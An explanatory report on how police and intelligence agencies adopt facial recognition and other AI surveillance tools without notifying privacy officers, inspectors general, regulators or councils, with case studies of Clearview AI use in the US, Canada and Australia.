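# How government agencies evade internal oversight when adopting AI tools

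## Who is supposed to know when an agency adopts an AI tool

In most democracies, police forces, border agencies and intelligence services are not allowed to adopt surveillance tools entirely on their own authority. Laws and internal rules require them to tell someone else, such as a privacy officer within the agency, an auditor, a regulator, a judge or an elected council. An oversight body is any office, court, regulator or committee with a legal duty to review what an agency does. A notification duty is a rule that the agency must tell an oversight body about a new tool or a new use of data. Oversight is usually called internal when the reviewing office is part of the agency or its government.

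These checks depend on overseers learning about a tool in time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked one law enforcement agency about face-matching systems owned by states, cities or companies. Officials said their staff used none. The agency then polled its staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on such a system, according to GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021).

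### What the tools do

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face, called the probe, into a template, which is a set of numbers describing the face. An algorithm then scores how similar that template is to others. In verification, the software compares one photo with another that is supposed to show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it compares one photo with a whole gallery and returns the closest faces. Investigators treat those faces as leads because a high score shows only that two faces are similar.

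Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, an error is unlikely when it checks a face against a single passport photo, but one search of ten million faces yields about 100 wrong candidates. The right person may not be in the gallery at all. Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019, as GAO noted, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 algorithms and found that accuracy varied widely by race or country of origin, sex and age, though for a few algorithms it could detect no such difference in false matches.

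A licence-plate reader is a camera, on a pole or a patrol car, with software that reads the plate of every passing vehicle and stores the number with the time and place. The software immediately checks each plate against a list of stolen or wanted cars. An officer can also type in a plate weeks later and see where the car has been, and if agencies pool their records, that history may cover many cities.

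Investigators use machine learning to analyse seized data when a raid or court order leaves them with copies of phones, laptops or servers that contain more messages and pictures than any team could read. Developers train a model on examples labelled by people until it can separate, say, photographs of weapons from other photographs. The model scores every file, and analysts open the highest-scoring ones first. The model will give some evidence low scores and some innocent material high ones. The copies also contain the correspondence of many people who are not suspects.

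Agencies get these tools in different ways. Camera networks need contracts and poles, while a face-matching account may need only a login. An agency's own analysts can build a model for seized data with computers and data the agency already has, and an overseer who watches only for purchases will miss it.

### The oversight bodies and their powers

| Oversight body | Who appoints it | What it may see | Can it order a tool stopped? |
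|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer or data protection officer | The agency or its head | Agency records that bear on personal data | Usually not; it advises and reports |
| US federal inspector general | The president with the Senate's consent, or the agency's head | Agency records, with narrow exceptions | No; it recommends and reports |
| EU data protection regulator | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, depending on the country | Personal data and whatever else its task requires | Yes, up to a permanent ban |
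| Judge who approves warrants | The executive, other judges or voters | What the officer puts in the application | Only for the search in question |
| Legislative committee | The legislature, from its own members | What agencies supply and what it can compel | Not alone; the full legislature can change the law or the budget |
| City council | Voters | Budgets, contracts and police reports | Yes, where it controls the money or local law requires its approval |
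| Police commission | Usually the mayor or council | Whatever the city's charter allows | Some set binding policy, others only advise |

The privacy officer of the US Department of Homeland Security, which contains the border and immigration agencies, has broad access to information but little authority to give orders. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the secretary of the department appoints and supervises this official, whose duties include assuring that new technologies do not erode privacy protections. The officer may read any relevant record in the department and reports to Congress without anyone in the department editing the text first. But before investigating a suspected violation, the officer must offer the matter to the inspector general and may have to wait 30 days for an answer. The officer can subpoena only people and bodies outside the federal government, and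 only if the secretary approves. None of the listed powers is a stop power, meaning legal authority to block, suspend or end the use of a tool.

The counterpart in European police forces is the data protection officer, an employee who must independently check that the agency handles personal data lawfully. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, says the officer's role is to help the authorities comply. US agencies must also have a chief AI officer. OMB, the White House budget office, told each agency to keep its existing officer or name one in Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The chief AI officer must both promote the adoption of AI and manage its risks, which is awkward because the same person can waive the safeguards.

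An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within government, with protected independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counted 70 of them in July 2026. The president nominates half, subject to Senate confirmation, and agency heads appoint the other half. Most can subpoena documents, and an agency's head cannot normally forbid an audit. If an inspector general reports a flagrant problem, the head must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. However, the office's audits and investigations end in recommendations.

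This protection has limits. In some national security matters, a department's secretary may halt an inquiry, but must give the inspector general written reasons, and Congress must then be told. Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026) reports that a Homeland Security official stressed this power in February 2026. The president can also remove presidentially appointed inspectors general after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 without giving notice and called it "a very standard thing to do". According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that the removals were improper but did not reinstate anyone at that stage, because Trump could have given notice and removed them again.

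Regulators in the European Union have corrective powers that privacy officers and inspectors general lack. *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), which governs how police handle personal data, requires every member state to give its regulator effective corrective powers. Its examples include a warning before processing begins, an order to comply or to erase data, and a temporary or permanent ban on processing. The directive does not cover national security, so a country's intelligence service may answer to a different body with weaker powers, or with none over its choice of tools.

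A judge who reads a warrant application decides only whether the evidence justifies the requested search, and can refuse or narrow the warrant. The judge does not decide whether the police should own the software that produced the suspect's name, and won't learn about the software from the affidavit if the officer leaves it out. In most US jurisdictions, officers need no warrant to run a photo they lawfully hold through a face-matching system, so the first judge to hear of the tool may be the one at trial, if defence lawyers find out and object.

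Elected bodies have less precise means of oversight. A congressional committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and its members can write a ban into a spending bill, but both chambers must pass it. Some city councils have more direct control. Ordinances in Seattle and Oakland, for example, require the police to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The powers of police commissions vary most. In Los Angeles, five civilians appointed by the mayor set policy for the police department, while elsewhere a commission may do little more than hear complaints.

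### Where notice can fall due

Suppose a US federal police agency wants a phone app that lets officers photograph a stranger and search a gallery of ten million faces.

The purchase is the first chance for anyone to learn that an agency is adopting the app. OMB officials told GAO that the E-Government Act of 2002 and budget office policy require an agency to assess the privacy implications when it buys outside technology that processes personal information. A contract also creates records, such as a budget line, a purchase order and a signature. An officer creates none of these by accepting a free trial, or by emailing the photo to a friend in the state police and asking for a search.

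Next, the agency may try the app with a few dozen officers. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards in the OMB memorandum if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them. Where possible, the people involved should also be able to opt in or out, which is hard to arrange for people whom police photograph on the street. The memorandum sets no maximum number of months or officers for a "limited" pilot, so an agency in a hurry has a reason to keep calling its pilot limited.

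An agency should complete a privacy review before it uses an AI tool on real people. In a US federal agency, the review starts with a privacy threshold analysis, a short form the privacy office uses to decide whether the tool needs further review. If it does, as a face-matching app would, the agency writes a privacy impact assessment describing what the system collects, why, and with what risks. The agency normally publishes this assessment, which is often the first sign to outsiders that the tool exists.

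Article 28 of the European Union directive would require a European police force with the same app to consult an outside regulator before beginning any risky processing. The force must hand over its impact assessment and, on request, any other information the regulator needs to judge whether the processing complies. If the regulator thinks the plan is unlawful, it has six weeks, which it can extend by a month, to advise the force in writing. But the duty to consult covers processing that will form part of a new filing system, so a force that uses new software on a database it has kept for years can argue that it has created no new filing system.

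In the United States, agencies face the most paperwork when they deploy a tool. OMB presumes that AI is "high-impact" when law enforcement uses it to identify suspects, match biometrics, track private vehicles over time in public or carry out digital forensics, which covers all the technologies described above. Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must comment on the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to adopt these practices, and each agency must itself safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet them.

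The agency has two permitted ways to avoid the requirement. Its chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days. Or the agency may decide that the app is not high-impact because its output is not a "principal basis" for any decision, since the software only suggests names and a detective decides what to do with them. Almost every police force describes face matches as leads, so an agency can almost always make this argument. It must put the decision in writing, and the budget office can see the document on request.

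Change of use is the easiest point to miss. Suppose the agency bought the app to check staff passes at its own gates, and a year later officers use it at a demonstration. Nobody has signed a new contract, and the privacy assessment on the website still describes the original use. Under the OMB memorandum, a change of context, scope or purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading counts as a significant modification and calls for a new assessment. But somebody has to notice the change first, and the officers who know about it do not usually read OMB memoranda.

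Finally, most federal agencies must compile an AI use-case inventory, a yearly list of their uses of AI, and publish most of it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required the list to include tools in development or acquisition, pilots, tools in operation and tools retired since the previous year. Each entry has a field for a link to the privacy impact assessment, so an overseer who sees an empty field beside a face-matching app knows to ask about it. An agency may leave an entry out of the public version if disclosure law allows, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. Agencies sent their 2025 lists to OMB by December 22 and had until January 28 to publish them. An app that an agency conceives and launches in February can therefore run for most of a year before the agency has to list it.

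ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. The updated list for 2024 had 2,133. The lists are also inconsistent from year to year. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that can match faces, was in the 2023 inventory but missing from the Justice Department's 2024 list. Even an agency that took all of these steps would be following incomplete instructions. GAO (2026) found that the budget office's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in federal AI use.

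### Four kinds of conduct

When an overseer learns late that an agency has adopted an AI tool, the overseer may have been deceived, or the agency may not have known either. These cases look much the same from outside but call for different remedies.

Sometimes an agency does not know which AI tools its own employees use. In 2021 GAO found that 13 of the 14 federal agencies that used outside face-matching systems in criminal investigations had no mechanism to track which ones their employees used. Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators said they did not track the systems because they did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service said the owner was responsible for governing their use. An agency cannot notify anyone of use it does not track, so a stricter notification duty will not help until the agency starts tracking that use. By mid-2022 only three of the 13 had begun to do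 so, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use increasing at US federal agencies faster than oversight*.

In other cases the agency knew about the tool but owed no notice because of a gap in the rules. Intelligence agencies are the clearest American example. OMB encourages but does not require them to follow the safeguards for high-impact AI. They and the Defense Department are also exempt from the inventory, so an intelligence agency that leaves a model off the public list has not broken the inventory rule. The pilot that never ends and the old database with new software on top are similar, except that the agency is relying on its own reading of the rule, and a regulator or court may read it differently.

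To prove that an agency failed to give required notice, a critic must identify the rule, show that it covered the tool, and show that the deadline passed without notice. The FBI entry's absence from the list is not enough to prove this, because the bureau may have dropped the software, categorized it differently, lawfully withheld it, or simply left it out.

When an agency refuses an overseer's request for information, the overseer already knows enough to ask, unlike in the other cases. The dispute is then about access, often direct access, which lets the overseer search the agency's systems instead of receiving extracts the agency has chosen. In a March letter to Congress, the Homeland Security inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, listed 11 denials of access and called them systematic obstruction. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached Cuffari's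 letter to one of his own. The department's secretary at the time, Kristi Noem, denied blocking Cuffari and said he only had to explain what he needed and why.

These findings don't show what anyone intended. A late form may be the work of an overloaded office, and the officials who wrongly told GAO that their staff used no outside systems had their answer corrected by their own poll. Proving concealment requires evidence of what people knew and what they did about it, such as a legal opinion that notice was due, an instruction to keep a tool out of reports, or a statement to an overseer that the speaker knew was false. Conduct that begins in ignorance can also continue knowingly. An agency that discovers its officers' private accounts in March, and by September has neither stopped them nor told its privacy officer, can no longer claim it did not know.

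## What research on inspectors general and intelligence oversight predicts

Long before agencies had face-matching software, scholars were studying how overseers learn what agencies do. Most of their work concerns the US Congress and the intelligence agencies, especially the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Overseers face much the same difficulty with AI tools. They have to learn about a practice, and then they need a reason to act and enough power to change it.

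### Patrols, alarms and secrecy

A legislature can routinely inspect an agency by reading its documents, commissioning studies, visiting its offices and holding hearings. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called this police-patrol oversight. They contrasted it with fire-alarm oversight, in which Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor an agency and raise problems. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe patrols as centralized, active, direct and costly. Fire alarms cost Congress less because others do the monitoring. On this view, a committee that holds few hearings may still have some control over an agency, since officials who expect complaints have a reason to behave.

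Fire-alarm oversight depends on affected people noticing a problem and reporting it. A rancher who loses a grazing permit knows about it and whom to call. But police don't notify the people in a face-matching gallery after each search, and someone whose name came up in one may only ever hear that officers "developed a lead".

In intelligence, secrecy also weakens the organizations that might expose problems. Zegart noted in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that members of the intelligence committees have to master technical subjects without the watchdog groups that inform legislators in other fields. Without such groups, exposure depends on leaks. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA prompted dozens of reform proposals in 2013, more than a decade after the agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

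Someone also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew a good deal about the procedures that help Congress control agencies but far less about why individual legislators decide to step in. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, revised the theory so that how much a legislature learns depends on design, including how hard it is for an outsider to sound the alarm. Congress can therefore partly offset secrecy by making alarms easier to sound, for example by requiring agencies to publish inventories or by protecting whistleblowers, though people still can't complain about a tool they have never heard of.

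### Why legislators rarely patrol

If secrecy keeps outsiders from alerting Congress to problems, Congress has to look for them itself. Zegart interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 241 for the Commerce Committee.

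She blamed incentives more than executive secrecy. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because Iowa's voters and farm groups reward it. No state has a comparable bloc of intelligence voters, and members can't tell constituents what the committee does. Only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked in an intelligence agency. House rules also moved members off the Intelligence Committee after four terms, about when they had learned the subject. Congress's auditors at GAO couldn't make up for this, because the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept them out of the CIA and many other intelligence agencies for more than 40 years.

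The intelligence committees had less power over budgets than they seemed to. They could recommend cutting a program, but the appropriations committees controlled the funds, and agencies that disliked one committee's answer went to the other. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted to cancel a classified satellite program and that appropriators had overruled it. Gibson similarly concluded that intelligence agencies, rather than the many bodies that oversee them, end up dictating policy.

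Later research is more favourable to Congress. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do. These findings cover the executive branch as a whole, so they are compatible with Zegart's claim that Congress oversees intelligence less well than other subjects.

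*Tip-toeing through the tulips with Congress* is a more direct challenge. It uses the Congressional Record, statistical models and case histories to argue that congressional attention constrained presidents' use of covert action to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Attention made these operations riskier and more politically damaging, whether or not a formal rule applied. Zegart had allowed for a similar effect. Intelligence officials told her of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning that an agency may drop a plan because someone might have to defend it at a hearing. She conceded that this looks like no oversight at all from outside.

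The two accounts are probably both right about their own subjects. Congressional attention came mainly from fights over abuses of executive power, and overthrowing a government is much more likely to start such a fight than buying a software licence. Zegart also doubted that full disclosure alone would help much, since a briefing is only as good as the questions members ask. If nobody on a committee would ask how often a new face-matching model is wrong, the committee learns little more from a briefing than that the model exists.

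### Overseers inside the agency

Inspectors general can read classified files without waiting for a complaint, so they are the closest thing to a police patrol inside a secret agency. *Protecting Rights from Within?* (Sinnar 2013) examines five of their investigations at the CIA and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. The subjects included CIA interrogations, the detention of immigrants after September 11 and military monitoring of protests. The investigations varied widely in independence and rigor, but the best exposed violations of law that no court had reviewed.

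*Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar 2012) describes a practice similar to the undisclosed use of a tool. The FBI obtained customers' phone records hundreds of times by sending companies "exigent letters". In these letters, the FBI falsely claimed that agents had already requested grand jury subpoenas, and it cited urgency even when there was no emergency. No one could sue over the practice while it was unknown. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed the letters in 2007, and the FBI banned them. Their use had already dropped sharply after the inspector general's investigation became known.

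The bureau then asserted a new legal basis for asking companies for the same records, and by 2012 Congress had not acted on the inspector general's request to control it. Sinnar found that the other strong reviews also produced transparency and better internal procedures, but did not hold senior officials accountable or reduce the agency's discretion much. Inspectors general also avoided constitutional questions, and agencies could make their work difficult. In 2007 the CIA began investigating its own inspector general, who had criticized its interrogations. His office ended up with an ombudsman to hear complaints against him and a new "quality control" officer.

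Inspectors general can't enforce their recommendations, so their influence depends on other people. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* lists their usual means as publishing a report, prompting criticism from Congress or the press, and referring a matter to law enforcement. Sinnar thought that lacking enforcement power left them freer to criticize, and she advised Congress to strengthen them only modestly.

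All of this evidence comes from a period when presidents mostly left inspectors general in place, which ended with President Trump's removals. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* judges the common view that he has brought them under his control to be "largely, but not entirely, correct", and blames Congress for much of it. Sinnar's argument still partly holds, because she warned that presidents could undermine the office and that it could not replace external review. But her best cases now show only what an inspector general can do when the president and the agency tolerate one. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) proposes a separate Office of Government Integrity to detect and disclose misuse of the government's technical systems and data.

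Privacy and civil rights offices have even less protection. In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014), who had run the civil rights office at Homeland Security, used the title phrase for offices that exist to promote a value their agency might otherwise neglect. Such an office can join working groups, give advice, investigate complaints and report to Congress, but it normally can't overrule anyone. The 2013 version of *Offices of Goodness* identified two ways for it to fail. Colleagues may ignore it, or its staff may come to think as their colleagues do. To avoid both, it needs outside support from Congress, the courts or advocacy groups.

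Secrecy cuts off much of that support. Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA* examines the civil liberties office that the NSA opened in 2014, which began with a director and six other staff in an agency with hundreds of compliance employees. At other agencies, such an office can publicly endorse a program in return for changes, release documents, or brief outside groups. The NSA's office could do little of this because the programs were secret, so the agency could disregard its views with few consequences. Security clearances also took months, and most of the first hires came from within the NSA.

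Adrian Vermeule's review of Schlanger's article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, argued that she had underrated these offices. In his view, organizations often neglect a value because nobody at the meeting thinks of it, and one person there can correct that without any power to give orders. He accepted that such a person may be helpless against "willful and deliberate abuse". But an officer can only raise the issue at meetings she knows about. If a unit starts using an app without filing a privacy threshold analysis, the privacy officer has no chance to raise privacy concerns.

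*Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar 2015) compares three of these institutions. A civil rights office struggled for influence under several administrations, while an inspector general exposed violations and prompted reform. The Snowden leaks gave a civil liberties board, which the president had neglected, the influence that its legal mandate had not.

### "Can we?" and "should we?"

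Agencies with large legal departments may follow every rule and still adopt tools their overseers would have rejected. Schlanger's *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) argues that the NSA works this way. Reforms in the 1970s gave surveillance rules the status of law, let a court enforce some of them, and put lawyers in a strong position. The agency learned to ask whether it could lawfully do something, but not whether it should.

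Schlanger's main example is a dispute in March 2004. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, refused to reauthorize a program that collected records of Americans' internet communications, and the attorney general backed him from a hospital bed. Four months later, a secret court approved the same collection under a different legal authority. The lawyers had won, but the program continued under judges' supervision. In *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, published in Just Security, Schlanger added that legal compliance takes up so much attention that little remains for weighing a program's benefits against its drawbacks. Court approval also makes a program harder to change, because defenders can cite it as proof that nothing is wrong.

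Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer, thought this was too kind. In Just Security's *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, she argued that after September 11 the NSA did whatever seemed useful against terrorism and used lawyers to justify it. President Bush approved the surveillance before the lawyers reviewed it, and the attorney general certified its legality on the day he first heard of it. Officials kept the main legal memos in a safe, and even the NSA's lawyers could not read them. When a senator asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, he answered "no, not wittingly", and later defended this by giving "collect" a special meaning.

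The dispute between Granick and Schlanger matters for notification duties because a clearer rule will work much better on an agency that obeys rules than on one that redefines their terms. The 2004 episode is some evidence against Granick's view, because lawyers who merely ratified decisions would not have refused to sign. It is also evidence against Schlanger's view, because the collection had by then run for more than two years without court approval. Granick accepted that the NSA had come to take compliance very seriously, but suspected that it did so to keep the court's judges willing to approve its requests.

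### Tools that arrive with a grant

Local police can often acquire costly tools without the city council noticing, even though the council controls their budget. Crump (2016), in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, explained that federal grants pay for much of the equipment, and that the agencies awarding them do not check that local elected officials understand what they are accepting. One Homeland Security program alone gave states $9.9 billion between 2003 and 2014. In Seattle, councillor Nick Licata arrived at a committee meeting to find surveillance drones on the table. "We didn't even know we owned drones," he said. The members were told that they had approved the purchase two years earlier.

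San Diego's police got face recognition in a similar way. In 2007 the US Justice Department gave $418,000 to a regional police data agency, which appears to have put the software into use in 2011. Officers photographed people with a tablet and searched local booking photos for a match. The agency belonged to an association of local governments, whose board consisted of elected officials. A committee between the board and the agency had nine police members and six elected officials, and a subcommittee almost entirely of police chiefs held most of the real authority.

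The program was revealed in November 2013 by two outside groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Investigative Reporting. By then officers had 178 tablets that could run it. Board members said they had been only dimly aware of it, although face recognition had been on the committee's published agenda that January. Information about the program had not gone beyond a committee on which the police had a majority, though the data agency had not exactly hidden it.

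An internal review recommended giving elected members a one-vote majority on that committee. The police chiefs asked for an equal voice, arguing that they were the experts, with "hundreds of years of experience" between them. Their argument had some merit on technology, because the data agency had spent years vetting suppliers. Escondido's mayor, Sam Abed, replied that elected officials should set policy because they answer to the voters. The board gave each side six votes, but it also required that it approve all future applications for federal grants. This requirement closes the route Crump described only for tools bought with grants.

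*The Double Black Box* (2025), by the law professor Ashley Deeks, examines secrecy and technical opacity together. National security agencies are a black box to outsiders because their work is classified. A machine-learning system can be a second black box, because even its operators may be unable to explain why it flagged one person and not another. An overseer with access to the classified material may therefore still be unable to judge the tool. Human analysts are opaque too, but software has the advantage that it can be rerun on a thousand test cases. The overseer benefits from this only if the agency keeps the model and its logs and allows the test, which in practice requires direct access and technical staff.

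### A simple model of notice and silence

An example with invented numbers helps show how these arguments fit together. Suppose an agency gives notice of a new tool only if the burden of doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for silence, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Giving notice is a burden of 10 units, mostly from delay. The penalty is 20 units, which might include a hearing, bad press and one or two dismissals, and the chance of detection is 30%. The expected penalty is therefore 6 units, which is less than 10, so the agency stays silent.

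| Change | Cost of notice | Chance of detection | Penalty | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 30% | 20 | 6 | Silence |
| Better detection | 10 | 60% | 20 | 12 | Notice |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 30% | 40 | 12 | Notice |
| Faster review | 5 | 30% | 20 | 6 | Notice |

With a penalty of 20, the agency gives notice once the chance of detection passes 50%. If the chance of detection stays at 30%, the penalty has to exceed 33. An overseer who can't raise the penalty or the chance of detection can get the same result by reviewing tools faster. The drop in exigent letters before the inspector general reported fits the model, since the chance of detection had risen but the FBI had not yet been penalized. But the drop may also have happened because the inquiry prompted agents to look up the rules.

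An overseer with the power to stop a tool can receive less notice than one without it. Suppose the tool is worth 40 units to the agency and the overseer would block it one time in four. Giving notice now carries an expected loss of 20 units, 10 from the delay and 10 from the risk of losing the tool. If the overseer treats a tool it discovers exactly as it would treat one it had been told about, staying silent carries a 30% chance of detection and a loss of 30 units if detected, for an expected loss of 9. The agency will give notice only if the chance of detection exceeds 67%, up from 50% when the overseer could block nothing. If the overseer shuts down every undisclosed tool it finds, that threshold falls to 33%.

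The model assumes that somebody made a choice, so it does not fit the agencies in GAO's survey that weren't tracking what their staff used. It also treats the agency as one person, although the detective who runs a search benefits from the lead and the chief has to answer for the search at a hearing. Finally, it leaves out habit. Staff may see new software on a familiar database as a routine upgrade.

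Many officials also give notice because they think it is part of the job. For *The Accountable Bureaucrat*, Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed officials at numerous agencies and concluded that everyday practices and relationships inside agencies support accountability in ways that elections and courts can't achieve alone. Giving notice can also benefit an agency, as Schlanger's account of court approval suggests, because a program is easier to defend once a judge has approved it.

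Raising detection rates and penalties has a drawback. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, warns that external monitoring can make officials fear investigation too much. They may then avoid useful tools, or report so many trivial tools that the overseer misses an important one.

### Testable predictions

1. Outsiders such as journalists will uncover tools that leave public traces, for instance in contracts or court files. Tools inside classified systems will come to light through insiders or through overseers with direct access.
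2. Free trials, borrowed accounts and models that agencies build themselves will escape notice for longer than tools that need a contract or a vote.
3. Internal privacy offices will correct neglect once they hear of a tool. They will fail where agency leaders have decided to go ahead without them.
4. Overseers who can only recommend will obtain disclosure and new procedures, but the agency will usually keep the capability, sometimes on a new legal basis.
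5. Use of a questionable tool will fall when staff learn that an overseer is looking, before anyone imposes a penalty.
6. If Schlanger is right, agencies will exploit gaps but obey clear rules. If Granick is right, they will also reinterpret clear rules that get in their way.
7. Overseers with stop power will receive less voluntary notice than advisers do, unless an agency that stays silent is sure to lose the tool.

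## Clearview AI: officers who adopted a tool without telling their own agencies

Clearview AI is an American company that copied more than three billion photographs from social media and other websites and built a search engine for faces. When an officer uploads a photo, the search engine returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from, which may include the person's name.

Clearview gave police free trial accounts. Four Australian forces took them up, according to iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* (2021). Free trials leave no purchase records, so the people who approve an agency's spending had no chance to notice them. Agencies didn't have to negotiate terms either. Canada's national police used both free and paid accounts under Clearview's standard terms of service, although officers were sending the company pictures of suspects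 and victims. Many police users kept no log of their searches, although Clearview did.

### What US agencies knew about their own staff

GAO made the fullest count of such accounts. It surveyed 42 of the 86 federal agencies known to employ law enforcement officers, emailing a questionnaire between April and November 2020, and every agency answered. The questionnaire covered agencies' own systems from January 2015 onward, but outside systems only from April 2018. GAO chose the shorter period because some agencies had warned, when it tested the questions, that they did not track outside systems and could not guarantee their answers. The totals are therefore probably too low.

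Seventeen agencies reported using a facial recognition system owned by another organization. Ten had used Clearview, and ten had used a private service on a free trial. The Postal Inspection Service's trial with another company, Vigilant Solutions, lasted about ten months in 2017. The US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on its own free trial, so no federal employee needed an account.

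Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was the only one of the 14 investigating agencies with a way to track its staff's use of outside systems, and it was still drawing up its list of approved tools in November 2020. GAO did not name the agency that had to correct its denial after polling its staff. Officials at another agency also polled their field staff, but the staff answered from memory, and the officials would not promise that the result was complete.

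Some agencies disputed the finding. The Treasury Department said its tax investigators already had ways to track outside systems, though the investigators had told GAO they did not track them. The Postal Service said it tracked some systems and only needed to add the rest. GAO kept its recommendations to both agencies.

The agencies' own privacy staff should have been told about these tools. But the budget office's rule on privacy assessments applies when an agency procures outside technology, and an employee who accepts a free login can argue that he has procured nothing. GAO could not order any agency to stop using the tools. It made 26 recommendations, asking each of the 13 agencies that did not track the systems to start tracking them and then to assess their risks.

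### Canada: a wrong answer to the regulator

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, falsely denied using Clearview when the federal privacy commissioner's office asked on January 29, 2020. Charlie Angus, a member of parliament, had complained to the commissioner in late January about possible police use of the software. The RCMP also promised a privacy impact assessment before it deployed any facial recognition. It had already bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its staff had opened 17 trial accounts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021).

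The RCMP explained that its privacy unit had consulted the force's technical experts and that none of them knew about the accounts, which were spread over five divisions. The force corrected its answer in February, after news broke that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP.

Government policy required the RCMP to notify the commissioner of any planned initiative that could affect Canadians' privacy, early enough to discuss it, and to complete an impact assessment for new or substantially changed programs. The RCMP did neither. Its only written references to these assessments were in its information technology manuals, and officers could try new techniques with local approval. The RCMP did not suggest that any of the account holders had broken an internal rule.

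The force then struggled to account for its officers' searches. In May 2020 it reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects on the run, and 45 tests on staff, other volunteers or inanimate objects. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP replied that one "use" could cover several searches, for example of the same child at different ages, and that it could no longer check individual searches because it had lost access to Clearview on July 6. But it still had access when it reported the 78 uses. The RCMP had said that it used the software primarily to find and rescue sexually abused children, but the commissioner concluded that only about 6% of the searches appeared to be for identifying victims, and that the force had not accounted for about 85%.

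The commissioner's office recommended that the RCMP stop using Clearview during the investigation. The RCMP refused, though in March it restricted the software to identifying child victims and to emergencies, with a senior officer's approval. The commissioner and three provincial regulators were also investigating Clearview, and the RCMP's use of the software ended in July 2020 because the company left the Canadian market. By then the RCMP had completed only a checklist for deciding whether it needed an impact assessment.

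In June 2021 the commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act. He reasoned that because Clearview had gathered the pictures unlawfully, the police could not lawfully collect them from the company. The RCMP disagreed, saying that the act did not require it to check whether a supplier had followed the law and that it lacked the expertise to do so. It still agreed to all his recommendations and had 12 months to set up training, central tracking of new techniques and checks before their use. It had already opened a National Technology Onboarding Program in March to vet new tools. In its *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the RCMP called the findings an important step towards further guidance on new technology.

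### Australia: ten accounts in one unit

In Australia, the first false answers went to journalists and the public. Ten members of a child protection unit led by the Australian Federal Police (AFP) registered for trials after hearing about Clearview from other authorities. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI* reports that nobody outside the unit's command knew about the trial, which ran from November 2, 2019 to January 22, 2020. Officers uploaded pictures of themselves, suspects and victims. The New Daily's *Documents reveal AFP's use of controversial facial recognition technology Clearview AI* (2020) describes emails showing that staff searched for five "persons of interest".

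In a press article dated January 21, the day before the trial ended, an AFP spokesperson denied that the force used Clearview. On February 13 the AFP refused three freedom of information requests, saying it had identified no relevant information. These details come from *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw that reproduces much of the regulator's ruling. iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI* reports that the AFP repeated its denial even after BuzzFeed News had named it as a user from leaked records, then confirmed a "limited pilot" in written answers to parliament.

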